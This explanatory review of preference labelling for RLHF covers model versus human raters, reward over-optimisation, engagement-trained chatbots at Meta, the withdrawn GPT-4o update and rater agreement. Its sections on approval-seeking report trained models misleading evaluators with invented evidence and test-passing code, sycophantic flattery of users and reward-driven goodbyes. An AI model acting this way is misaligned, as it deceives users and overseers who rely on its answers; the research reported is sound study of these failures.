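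A model's judgement depends partly on how it is asked to compare answers. Dubois and colleagues found that models tended to prefer whichever answer came first, so they randomised the order. Models also favoured their own answers. ChatGPT often declined to choose, saying that it depended on personal preference. The researchers made words such as "Neither" less likely in its replies, and asked for a short explanation followed by a true-or-false entry.

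*AIR* (2025) compared ways of collecting labels from models. It got the best results by asking a model to score each answer separately, with simple instructions, and always taking its most likely reply. Christiano and colleagues found that people, by contrast, compare more consistently than they score. But *AIR* judged the labels by how well the models trained on them did on benchmarks, so its results do not show whether the labels resembled human ones.

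### An imitation crowd

Dubois and colleagues wanted their simulated raters to disagree as people do. They created 13 raters from three OpenAI models: five from GPT-4, four from ChatGPT and four from an older model, Davinci003. They gave the raters different examples and formats, and told one to prefer long answers and another to prefer short ones. For the training data, they also replaced half of the choices with random ones, which reversed about 25% of all choices.

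They then collected comparisons of answers to 10,000 instructions from 16 crowd workers who had agreed with the researchers more than 70% of the time on a qualification test. Without the coin tosses, the simulated raters matched the majority choice of three people 65% of the time, while another person matched it 66% of the time. People chose the longer answer 62% of the time, compared with 64% for the simulated raters.

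Models and people can have similar agreement rates but make different mistakes. The majority of four simulated raters and the majority of four people chose different answers on 38% of pairs. Chance explains part of that gap, because a vote of four is unreliable, but some of it is probably a lasting difference in judgement. The researchers also dropped one crowd worker who agreed with GPT-4 only about half the time, which slightly favours the models in any comparison with people.

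Their main test was whether simulated raters would rank training methods as people do. They trained each method once on simulated comparisons and once on human ones, starting from the same small language model. Simulated raters judged the first version and people judged the second. The table shows how often each version's answers beat those of Davinci003.

| Training method | Simulated raters throughout | People throughout |
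|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a reward model | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Choosing the best of 1,024 answers with a reward model | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Imitating answers that a reward model chose | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Imitating 52,000 example answers, no comparisons | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| Imitating 10,000 example answers, no comparisons | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Imitating the preferred answer in each pair | 36.6% | 37.9% |

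The two rankings have a correlation of 0.94, and they differ only in the order of the two models that did not learn from comparisons. Dubois and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.98, but this includes systems they did not train, such as GPT-4 and an untuned model, which are easy to rank because they differ so much in quality. The agreement is encouraging, but the sample is very small, since only four of the six methods in the table learn from comparisons.

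The simulated raters matched people less well when judging ChatGPT, which was itself four of the 13 raters. People gave the reinforcement learning model a higher win rate than ChatGPT (55.1% to 52.9%), while the simulated raters put ChatGPT far ahead (61.4% to 46.8%). This may be partly because ChatGPT rated its own answers more highly. Length probably mattered too, because the researchers had asked ChatGPT for short answers and people tended to prefer long ones.

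### Why the simulated raters needed noise

Dubois and colleagues found over-optimisation when they trained on human comparisons, as Stiennon and colleagues had. It also appeared with the noisy simulated crowd, but not with a single GPT-4 rater that always gave the same answer to the same request. With that rater, choosing the best of 1,024 answers looked much better than reinforcement learning, but people preferred the results of reinforcement learning. A researcher who tested methods on the single rater before using human comparisons would therefore have picked the wrong method and optimised it for too long.

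Randomly reversing choices had more effect than using a variety of raters. Labels from all 13 raters together, without reversals, led to no over-optimisation. Labels from GPT-4 alone led to over-optimisation once the researchers reversed 25% of its choices. A reward model trained on contradictory labels makes more mistakes, which stronger optimisation can exploit.

The researchers tried several reversal rates and chose 25% because it was the lowest that produced over-optimisation, so the resemblance to human data is partly a result of tuning. The experiment shows that random errors can cause over-optimisation, but people's errors may be less random. The clean-label result also has a weakness, because GPT-4 judged systems trained on its own choices. People might have found that the answers got worse.

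For training a finished system, the noise was harmful. People judged models trained on each kind of label against Davinci003:

| Source of the comparisons | Win rate with human judges |
|---|---|
| People | 55% |
| One consistent GPT-4 rater | 50% |
| Noisy simulated crowd | 43% |
| None (starting model) | 44% |

The noisy simulated annotators were better for a trial run before using human data, but training on their labels gave no improvement that people could see. Training on GPT-4's consistent labels gave about half the improvement that human comparisons did. Today's models are far more capable than those of 2023, so the gap may have changed, but few later studies used human judges to measure it.

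### Judging the same content

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, collected human and model labels for the same 720 pairs of chatbot answers. The human raters were 33 people on a graduate computer science course. Two of them judged each pair, and they chose the same option 59% of the time, counting "no preference" as an option.

The models' labels correlated moderately with people's on which answer was better, but agreed poorly on how much better it was. The models also agreed with one another more than people agreed with one another. Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that this may reflect bias and a lack of diversity among the models, which a vote among several models would not remove.

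Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, compared ratings of 200 chatbot answers presented as text and as computer-generated speech. About nine people rated each answer in each form on a scale from 1 to 100, and OpenAI's GPT-4o rated them too. On average, GPT-4o's rating of an answer differed from the human average by 14 points for text and 12 for speech.

The answers came from a dataset in which people had rated replies to their own prompts. GPT-4o rated the answers about 10 points higher than those users did when it judged text, and 18 points higher when it judged speech. New human readers gave ratings within half a point of the original users' on average, while human listeners rated the answers 7 points higher.

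Broukhim and colleagues call model ratings viable proxies for human ones, but a developer cannot tell from the average error in ratings how often the model would choose the answer that people prefer. Adding 10 points to every rating would not change the model's comparisons, while errors that vary between answers can reverse a close comparison.

It also matters which people the model is supposed to replace. The readers and listeners preferred the same answer on only 53 of 100 prompts, about what chance would produce, so a model that perfectly predicted readers' choices could be nearly useless for training a voice assistant.

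### What people add to model labels

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) combined human and model labels in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They gathered 40 million public pairs and trained reward models on the 26 million that passed their checks. One of these is the public model tested in *DualEval*.

The researchers started with a set of pairs that people had checked carefully. They trained a reward model on labels from language models, then tested it on the human-checked pairs. They looked for unchecked pairs similar to the ones it got wrong and had a group of language models label them, giving those models similar human-labelled pairs as examples. After eight rounds, the researchers processed the remaining millions of pairs automatically.

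Liu and colleagues tested how much human checking helped in the first round by varying who checked the added pairs. The reward model's average benchmark score rose by 2.3 points when people did the checking, but by only 0.1 points, which could be chance, when language models did it alone. Including human-labelled examples in the language models' prompt raised the score by 0.9 points over ordinary model labelling, so a small amount of human work can improve many model labels.

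These people had to use a search engine to check facts and a language model to run code. They could also consult leading chatbots, as long as they made the final decision themselves. In a separate test, the researchers varied how much help the same people received.

| What the people could use | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No newly checked pairs | 71.0 | |
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 | +0.4 |
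| Also model-written notes on the task and what a good answer needs | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| Also search engines and language models | 74.2 | +3.2 |

Each level of help was tested on a different set of pairs, and the sets alone could account for differences of up to 0.6 points. The gain from unaided human judgement is smaller than that, so most of the measured human contribution comes from people working with tools. Crediting it to human preference alone would overstate what an ordinary rater adds.

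The average score also combines different kinds of benchmarks. Some use human votes, while others test whether a reward model can recognise a correct answer. Search engines and code checks should help most with those tests. The improvement shows that the labels became more useful for these benchmarks overall, which doesn't necessarily mean that they agree more closely with people.

### Model labels that appear to beat human ones

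Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, report that a very small language model can provide better training labels than people. They fitted it to 30% of the human comparisons in a dataset, then had it label the remaining pairs. A larger model learned from those labels, with each pair weighted by

weight = 2 × (P − 0.5)

where P is the probability that the small model gave to its chosen answer. A pair on which it was undecided, at 50%, has a weight of 0 and no effect on training. At 75% the weight is 0.5, and at 100% it is 1.

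The researchers graded each trained model by how often its answers scored higher than those of its starting model. With Qwen2.5-7B as the larger model, this rate averaged 70.6% after training on the weighted labels and 65.1% after training on all the human labels. Other reward models, mainly one from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, produced the scores, and no people judged the answers.

Using a model's judgements in place of human comparisons is circular as a test of human labels. If a reward model and a group of people agree on 70% of pairs, a system that always gives the answer people prefer will win only 70% of the reward model's comparisons. A system that always gives the answer the reward model prefers will win all of them, although people would prefer only 70% of its answers. A system's score can therefore rise while its answers move closer to the reward model's preferences and further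 from people's.

The small models' labels matched the human labels on only about 61% to 69% of pairs, depending on the dataset and model. Where the labels differ, a reward model cannot be used to establish which is right, especially if it shares tendencies with the small model. The small model is also a reward model, and both are fitted to comparisons with the Bradley-Terry formula.

Afzali and colleagues also used GPT-4 as a judge, and their method again did better on average. This makes it less likely that a quirk of one reward model explains the result, but the judgements still come from a model. On one of their three main datasets, even the labels in the "Human" column came from GPT-4. Each result comes from a single training run.

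The method may still have an advantage, since removing pairs with meaningless human labels should help. In one pair from the human dataset, someone asks why George Bush didn't go to war with Iraq, and both answers are "You're welcome." The small model gave that pair a weight of only 0.03. But it was also 99.99% confident in "You can download it from your browser" as an answer to someone who wanted to avoid paying taxes, so it can be highly confident in a bad choice between two bad answers.

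The advantage also disappeared when the larger model wrote new answers during training and the small one labelled them. On a dataset of chatbot conversations, the trained model then beat its starting point 55% of the time, compared with 85% when a separate reward model supplied the labels. On Reddit summaries, the figures were 46% and 67%. Afzali and colleagues attribute this to differences between the new answers and those the small model had learned to judge. A blind comparison by human judges would test the main claim.

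### Choosing which comparisons to send to people

If models are reliable on some pairs and people on others, a project can save money by dividing the work. In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected about 10,000 pairs with both human and model labels. They trained a program to predict how well a reward model would perform if trained on any mixture of the two, then chose the mixture with the best predicted performance. This mixture produced better reward models than human labels or model labels alone, and the method also worked in simulations on three other datasets. Human labels helped most on prompts that raised moderate safety concerns or were moderately complex.

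In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) start with a language model's labels for every pair and fit a reward model to them. They then rank the pairs by how strongly the reward model supports each label. They keep the labels with strong support, reverse those the reward model strongly contradicts, and have people judge pairs from among the doubtful ones. Then they refit the reward model and repeat the process.

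On two public datasets, one of chatbot conversations and one of Reddit summaries, the method matched the accuracy of full human labelling with only 6% to 7% of the human work. Xu and colleagues also report that systems trained on the resulting mix of labels outperformed those trained entirely on human labels. This second result is harder to interpret because their method treats human labels as correct. The mixed labels may contain fewer careless mistakes, or the test may have favoured something other than what the human raters wanted.

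Model ratings can also help decide how many people should judge each pair. Broukhim and colleagues found that people agreed more with one another when a model gave the two answers very different ratings. One person's rating picked the same winner as the full panel on 76% to 78% of prompts where the gap between the model's ratings was widest, but on 49% to 52% where it was narrowest. The researchers propose using two people instead of three when the gap is above 23 points for text or 9 points for speech, which would cut the cost of rating by a third for those prompts.

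Sending only doubtful pairs to people misses cases where the model is confidently wrong. Suppose a language model always prefers long answers but users want short ones. A reward model fitted to its labels will learn the same preference and assign those labels high confidence, so the pairs will never reach a person. Xu and colleagues guard against this by asking people to check a sample of the confident labels, less than 0.1% of the data. In a dataset of 100,000 pairs, that is fewer than 100 checks, which is enough to reveal a widespread disagreement but too few to find one that affects a small group of users.

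## What happens when a system is optimised for human approval?

Training on human comparisons can fail in two ways. The reward model may give high scores to answers that people would not like. Or people may like answers that do not meet the intended objective, in which case even a reward model that predicts their choices perfectly trains the wrong behaviour. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, separate these failures by checking whether each answer is correct, whether a person with limited time approves of it, and what score the reward model gives it, which is the only one of the three that training directly optimises.

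More comparisons can correct a reward model that mispredicts what people approve of, but if people approve of wrong answers, more comparisons from the same people will make the model more accurate at predicting that mistaken approval.

### How harder training can make answers worse

An answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Training reinforces high-scoring answers in either case, which leads to over-optimisation.

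Suppose half of a language model's answers are good and half are bad. The reward model gives every good answer a score of 1. It gives most bad answers a score of 0, but mistakenly gives one in 20 a score of 5. Given a good answer and a bad one, it scores the good one higher 95% of the time, which is better than any reward model described earlier did on human votes. Suppose we then use best-of-N, which keeps the highest-scoring of N answers to each prompt.

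| Answers per prompt (N) | Average score of the kept answer | Kept answers that are bad |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 50% |
| 4 | 1.3 | 15% |
| 16 | 2.3 | 33% |
| 64 | 4.2 | 80% |

With four answers to choose from, the reward model mostly filters out bad ones. With 64, there is an 80% chance that the set contains an overrated answer, which the reward model always picks. The average score rises in every row of the table, so it doesn't reveal the problem. Stiennon and colleagues' summaries got better and then worse in this way, and Dubois and colleagues reproduced the effect by adding random errors to simulated labels.

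Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a general formula for how best-of-N changes how common any trait is:

change in the trait's frequency = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

Here g is 1 if an answer has the trait and 0 otherwise, U is the fraction of the starting model's answers that score no higher than that answer, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. At N = 64, U^(N−1) is about 0.001 for an answer at the 90th percentile and 0.53 for one at the 99th. The result therefore depends almost entirely on the top few per cent of answers, while accuracy on held-out comparisons mostly reflects ordinary answers.

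### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

Han and colleagues tested three versions of Meta's chatbot on users. The versions differed only in how much weight their training gave to predicted heart reactions. Training for all three also used a helpfulness reward weighted at 0.7 and a safety reward weighted at 0.3.

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Replies containing "bye" | Average helpfulness score |
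|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 0.72% | 1.53 |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | 1.46 |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | 1.28 |

Replies received about one heart per thousand at the start, so a 28% rise means roughly 280 more hearts per million replies. The researchers' 95% interval is 19% to 37% for that rise and just under 1% to 19% for the smaller rise of 9.7%. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one user can send many. The 28% rise is convincing and much more certain than the 9.7% rise.

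The version with the highest weight on hearts also began ending conversations for no reason. When one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye repeatedly. Users often send a heart as they leave, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average message to receive one. The reward model learned to associate goodbyes with hearts, but the user's decision to leave may explain both. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them.

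Most of the other changes were in tone. Replies became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The reward model was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual replies, so Han and colleagues considered it useful only for improving tone or style.

Hearts were still increasing in the version with the needless goodbyes, so a developer who looked only at hearts would have released it. Han and colleagues did not report whether the goodbyes earned hearts. The drop in helpfulness comes from a reward model's scores, not from people who compared the three versions.

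A heart reaction to a reply carries less information than a comparison. The user has no alternative to weigh the reply against and no instructions about what to reward. A missing heart is very weak evidence that a reply was bad, since most good replies don't get one either.

### A higher score and less use

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the language model behind Meta's AI characters, which people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team's stated goal was engagement, which they measured by how regularly people used the characters (breadth) and how much those people used them (depth). The main reward model learned from comparisons in which trained raters chose the more engaging reply. For each release, the team randomly assigned some users to the new version and measured the results over seven days.

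The reward model mispredicted how people would respond to Version 12. On conversations from real users, it scored Version 12's replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, well above the 50% to 65% typical of successful releases. In the live test, breadth hardly changed (+0.05%) and depth fell by 2.9%, whereas the previous version had raised depth by 18.2%.

The reward model had preferred version 12 only 43.7% of the time on conversations from internal testers, which was a warning sign. Version 12 also used far more emojis. The team now treats a large gap between the two figures as a sign of over-optimisation and tries to keep the reward model's preference for a new version below 65%, ideally at about 60%. Engagement improved again in versions 13 to 15, but the 65% limit is a rule of thumb based on one failed release and a handful of successful ones.

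Reward models also went out of date quickly. One fitted to comparisons up to September 2024 matched raters on 73% of pairs from the latest batch of its data, but on only 56% to 58% of pairs from the next three batches. When raters chatted with the characters live, it matched them on 61% of pairs from the latest batch and on 50% to 51% from the next three, which is no better than chance. Adding fresh comparisons restored its accuracy. Christiano and colleagues also found, with Pong in 2017, that people have to keep judging the system as it changes.

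Some unwanted habits do not come from the reward model. When Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the replies before scoring them, the average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The language model was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

### Why Meta did not train directly on reactions

Nie and colleagues also trained models to predict whether a user would give a reply a thumbs-up, or continue the conversation within ten minutes. In a small study, both predictions correlated highly with the reward model learned from raters. The team still judged them unsuitable as direct rewards, for four reasons:

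- Users often ignore a clarifying question and give the thumbs-up to the final answer. A model fitted to these reactions prefers long answers to useful questions.
- Users tend to react at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, so the model favours flattery.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs between activities, such as romantic role-play and image generation. The model can predict reactions by recognising the activity, without judging the reply.
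- A user's mood earlier in the conversation affects the reaction, and the model gives too much weight to that mood and too little to the latest reply.

These problems may occur even when correlations are high. In Han and colleagues' study, predicted hearts closely matched actual hearts, but the chatbots had not been trained directly on hearts. Training a chatbot on them could lead it to produce many more of the replies that the prediction overrates.

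Nie and colleagues instead used the predicted reactions as extra scores when choosing training examples. For each prompt, an existing model wrote several replies, the software ranked them, and the best reply became an example to imitate if its score was high enough. The new model learns only from replies that an existing model writes, which limits the search for overrated replies but does not remove the risk. Han and colleagues also trained on the best of four replies at a time, but they repeated this for about 10,000 steps and ended up with the needless goodbyes.

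### What users write back

Users' follow-up messages can be more informative than their emojis because users may point out what was wrong with the reply. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on such messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

Clear feedback was uncommon. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, a language model classified 82% as expressing no opinion of the previous reply, 17% as negative and 1% as positive. The researchers had the language model sort messages into five levels, from outright rejection to explicit satisfaction, and counted some relevant follow-up questions as mildly positive. They then discarded the ambiguous middle level, leaving 186,000 examples in four levels.

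Their reward model needs no pairs. It estimates the chance that a user's satisfaction is above each of the lower three levels and adds them up:

score = 1 + P(above level 1) + P(above level 2) + P(above level 3)

If those chances are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the reply scores 2.6 on a scale from 1 to 4.

The larger version of this reward model picked the voter's choice 62.5% of the time on Frick and colleagues' test of votes from Chatbot Arena. Eight reward models trained in conventional ways scored between 59.2% and 64.6%. On a test where an appealing style can hide a wrong answer, the larger version scored 69.7% and the best of the eight scored 62.8%. Ordinary conversations therefore contain enough feedback to train a competitive reward model. With the same amount of data, reward models did better when the examples came from ten times as many people.

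Justified refusals caused trouble here too, because users sometimes complained when a chatbot rightly refused a request. *WildReward* used a language model to decide which complaints were justified, and corrected 572 of the resulting labels, about 0.3% of the data. Without these corrections, the smaller reward model's accuracy at recognising a proper refusal fell from 90.4% to 28.5%, but its accuracy at choosing a helpful answer to a harmless request rose from 72.0% to 97.0%. The corrections therefore also made the model more inclined to favour unnecessary refusals. A few hundred reactions can strongly affect a reward model. Because *WildReward* corrects some of them, it does not learn from unfiltered approval.

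Peng and colleagues then used the reward model to train a small Llama model on 20,000 prompts. Its average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when a conventional reward model chose the training examples. The largest gains came on two tests judged by language models, so it is unclear how much people would notice. They did not test full reinforcement learning because of the cost. Their results show that the feedback is useful for moderate training, but not that it would remain useful under the stronger optimisation that produced version 12 at Meta.

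### When people approve of wrong answers

Wen and colleagues tested whether training a language model for human approval leads people to accept more of its mistakes. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of more than 3,500 words and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. The researchers knew which answers and programs were correct.

The researchers hired 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or students, to judge the answers to the reading questions, with up to three minutes for each answer. Ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each one and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements, and neither knew whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

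For the reading task, the researchers used one reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes and another trained on people's judgements of similar arguments. They had too little human data for programming, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This imitated the student evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
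|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three experiments. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it measures how convincing the mistakes were.

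Carelessness does not explain the change, since evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task with both the untrained and trained models, and spent slightly longer on the trained models' programs. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their programs were harder to read but passed simple tests. One passed every test that an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's attempt was more readable and passed 58.3% of the full set, but it failed the evaluator's first test.

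Wen and colleagues presented this as something ordinary training can cause. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs may explain much of the result. During training, the software cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of the average passage length, so the language model usually lacked the information to answer. The reward models were not given the passage at all, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it.

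Chandna and colleagues repeated the reading experiment based on Chatbot Arena votes with these problems fixed, and accuracy rose with the reward model's score. They also switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering, so the longer passages may not account for the whole difference. They did not repeat the human evaluation or retrain the models in the other two experiments. The original team replied that cutting off long inputs is common in practice, and that hiding the passage imitates raters who have no time to check it.

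People did accept more wrong answers from the trained models, so the human judgements are still informative. But the rewards used to train those models were given without any way to check the facts, and the models could not answer some of the training questions. The result is therefore weak evidence about how often training with adequate information misleads people. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead in a further test, the models answered correctly more often and their remaining mistakes misled evaluators far less often.

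### Why approval can favour agreement

Even people with plenty of time to judge an answer may approve of it because it agrees with them. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a chatbot's tendency to endorse a user's views even when those views conflict with the facts or good judgement.

Shapira and colleagues calculate when training makes it worse. They start from the objective described earlier, in which a penalty with weight β keeps a language model close to its starting point. In the ideal case, training changes the probability of each answer y to a prompt x from p₀ to

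p(y | x) = p₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z

where r is the reward and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A smaller β means harder training.

Suppose a user states a false belief, and the reward model scores every answer that agrees one point higher than every answer that corrects it. If the starting model agrees half the time, training with β = 1 raises agreement to 73%, and training with β = 1/3 raises it to 95%. If the starting model agrees only 1% of the time, agreement rises to 2.7% and 17%, respectively. A model that rarely agrees at first changes much less under light training (β = 1), but harder training (β = 1/3) can still make agreement fairly common.

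The one-point advantage can come from the raters. If they tend to prefer answers that agree with the user, a reward model fitted to their choices will score those answers higher. Shapira and colleagues propose reducing the reward for answers that agree by just enough to stop training from increasing agreement. The method needs software that can recognise agreement, and it does not remove any sycophancy already in the starting model.

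In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants who received sycophantic answers about a conflict rated them higher in quality, trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again. They also became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the conflict. A reward based on their ratings would favour the sycophantic answers despite these effects.

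Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement or take over a personal decision. Severe cases were rare. The most common type, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average.

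Some users later regretted sending personal messages that Claude had drafted, but a rating given at the time of the draft could not reflect that regret. The higher ratings do not prove that the risky behaviour caused the approval, because people may rate conversations about relationships differently from those about code. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. It sometimes scored the riskier answer higher, so a broader set of instructions had not fully solved the problem.

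### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By 27 April, the company had noticed the problem and changed the model's standing instructions. The next day it began restoring the previous version.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the thumbs ratings probably made the shift larger because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

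OpenAI's pre-release checks did not stop the update. The new version did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and the positive user results were a main reason it released the update. User approval was also part of the reward. If users like being agreed with, measuring how much they like a model will not reveal sycophancy.

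OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter note about the same update, acknowledges that the company "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promises to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. OpenAI later said it would also test for sycophancy before releases and block them over concerns about behaviour, even when user tests look good.

OpenAI did not publish a test of the same update without the thumbs reward, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the sycophancy that reward caused. Most deployed systems are similarly hard to interpret because they train on several rewards at once. Adding one reduces the influence of the others, as the falling helpfulness scores at Meta also suggest.

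The thumbs data also differ from the comparisons that trained InstructGPT. A ChatGPT user rates a reply to their own message, often about their own opinions or plans. InstructGPT's contractors mostly judged answers to other people's prompts, so they had less reason to enjoy being agreed with. Contractors can still favour agreeable answers, but the GPT-4o update doesn't measure how strongly they do.

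## How consistent are raters with one another and with themselves?

The agreement rate is how often two raters choose the same option for the same pair. Test-retest consistency is how often one rater repeats a judgement when shown the same item again. Many projects report agreement rates, but few show raters the same item twice, so most can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from raters being inconsistent with themselves.

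### Five reasons why raters disagree

Some disagreements come from carelessness. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a chatbot that repeated the user's message instead of answering it. One rater scored this reply 47 out of 100 one time and 1 another time, and probably did not read it properly when giving the higher score.

Other pairs are so close in quality that raters struggle to choose between them. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early OpenAI paper, reports that its authors and their hired raters chose the same summary only 46% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Raters disagreed especially when the options were similar. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro (2026) had six people judge the same 120 pairs of answers, then excluded one who agreed less with the others. In 63%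 of the disagreements between two of the remaining five, one person called a tie and the other preferred one answer. When both people preferred an answer, they usually chose the same one.

Raters may also read the criterion differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one person may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Stiennon and colleagues published a pair of summaries on which seven raters split four to three. One summary covered the situation but got a detail wrong, while the other was accurate but missed the main point. Raters were told to look for both coverage and accuracy, and had to balance the two themselves.

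Even small changes in the instructions can lower agreement. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites a study in which reworded guidelines lowered kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, from 0.81 to 0.72, although the raters confirmed that the task was the same. Its own test with ten freelancers found a similar drop.

Two raters who understand the criterion in the same way may still have different tastes, for example if one prefers short answers and the other prefers detailed ones.

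Finally, a rater may have no preference and answer only because the form requires it. Ghafouri and colleagues trace this idea to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question again months later.

| Cause | If the same person judges again | What more labels do |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | The slip usually disappears | Correct answers outvote the slips |
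| Near-tie | The answer may change | The votes show that the pair is close |
| Different readings of the criterion | The answer stays the same | The votes count the readings, but clearer instructions would help more |
| Different tastes | The answer stays the same | The votes measure the split but do not remove it |
| No preference | The answer changes, or follows the wording or order | Random answers cancel out, but effects of wording and order remain |

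### What an agreement rate implies

Ouyang and colleagues found that the raters who supplied InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and that a separate group agreed 77.3% of the time. *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, reports 70% agreement on which answer is more helpful and 86% on which is less harmful. In *TaP* (2025), which describes a way to generate comparison data automatically, people agreed on nearly 80% of 300 samples. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, cites about 63% agreement between raters and researchers on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of chatbot comparisons.

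Agreement also varies by type of task. In *HREF* (2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, four people judged each pair. On average, each person matched the others 67% of the time, but the figure ranged from 60% to 74% across 11 kinds of task.

Suppose that every pair has one right answer, and that each rater independently gets it wrong with probability e. Two raters then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

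agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

Solving for e gives

e = (1 − √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

If two raters agree 73% of the time and err independently at the same rate, e, then each errs about 16% of the time. A perfect reward model would match only 84% of single labels, because the other 16% are wrong. The majority of three such raters would be right with probability (1 − e)³ + 3e(1 − e)², or about 93%.

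| Dataset | Agreement | Error rate per rater | Accuracy of a perfect reward model | Majority of three is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, rater and researcher | 63% | 25% | 75% | 85% |
| *RMB*, helpfulness | 70% | 18% | 82% | 91% |
| Stiennon and colleagues, Reddit summaries | 72% | 17% | 83% | 92% |
| Ouyang and colleagues, training raters | 72.6% | 16% | 84% | 93% |
| Ouyang and colleagues, separate raters | 77.3% | 13% | 87% | 95% |
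| *TaP* | about 80% | 11% | 89% | 96% |
| *RMB*, harmlessness | 86% | 8% | 92% | 98% |

The last three columns depend on the assumption that raters err independently. If all raters tend to prefer the same confident but wrong answer, the formula counts their agreement as evidence of accuracy. High agreement therefore can't rule out systematic bias.

### When there is no single right answer

The same agreement rate can also arise when raters make no mistakes. If, on every pair, 84% of people prefer one answer and 16% prefer the other, two people chosen at random will agree 73% of the time. Agreement would also be 73% if everyone agreed on 46% of pairs and people split evenly on the remaining 54%.

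| What produces 73% agreement | Best possible accuracy on single labels | Majority of three raters |
|---|---|---|
| One right answer per pair, which each rater misses 16% of the time | 84% | Right 93% of the time |
| A real 84–16 split on every pair | 84% | Finds the more popular answer 93% of the time, but 16% of people still prefer the other |
| Full agreement on 46% of pairs, an even split on the rest | 73% | No improvement |

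The highest possible accuracy can therefore be anywhere from 73% to 84%, depending on how disagreement is spread across the pairs. InstructGPT's reward models predicted about 70% of the choices of raters whose comparisons they were not trained on, which may be about 3 to 14 points below that maximum.

Stiennon and colleagues' data on Reddit summaries help narrow down why raters disagree. Single raters agreed with researchers on 72% of shared comparisons, and the majority vote of three raters agreed with them on 77%. If all raters and researchers erred independently at the same rate, the majority vote should have agreed with researchers 78% of the time. If the disagreement came entirely from pairs on which people were evenly split, that figure should have stayed at 72%. This suggests that most of the pairs had one summary that most people would choose. The calculation doesn't show whether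 the minority made mistakes or had different tastes.

The researchers themselves agreed with one another on about 65% of the hardest pairs and 80% of the easiest, and on about 95% when they discussed the comparisons. Many of their disagreements probably came from missed details or different readings of the criterion, which discussion can resolve. But discussion can also lead one person to give way to another.

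### What divides raters

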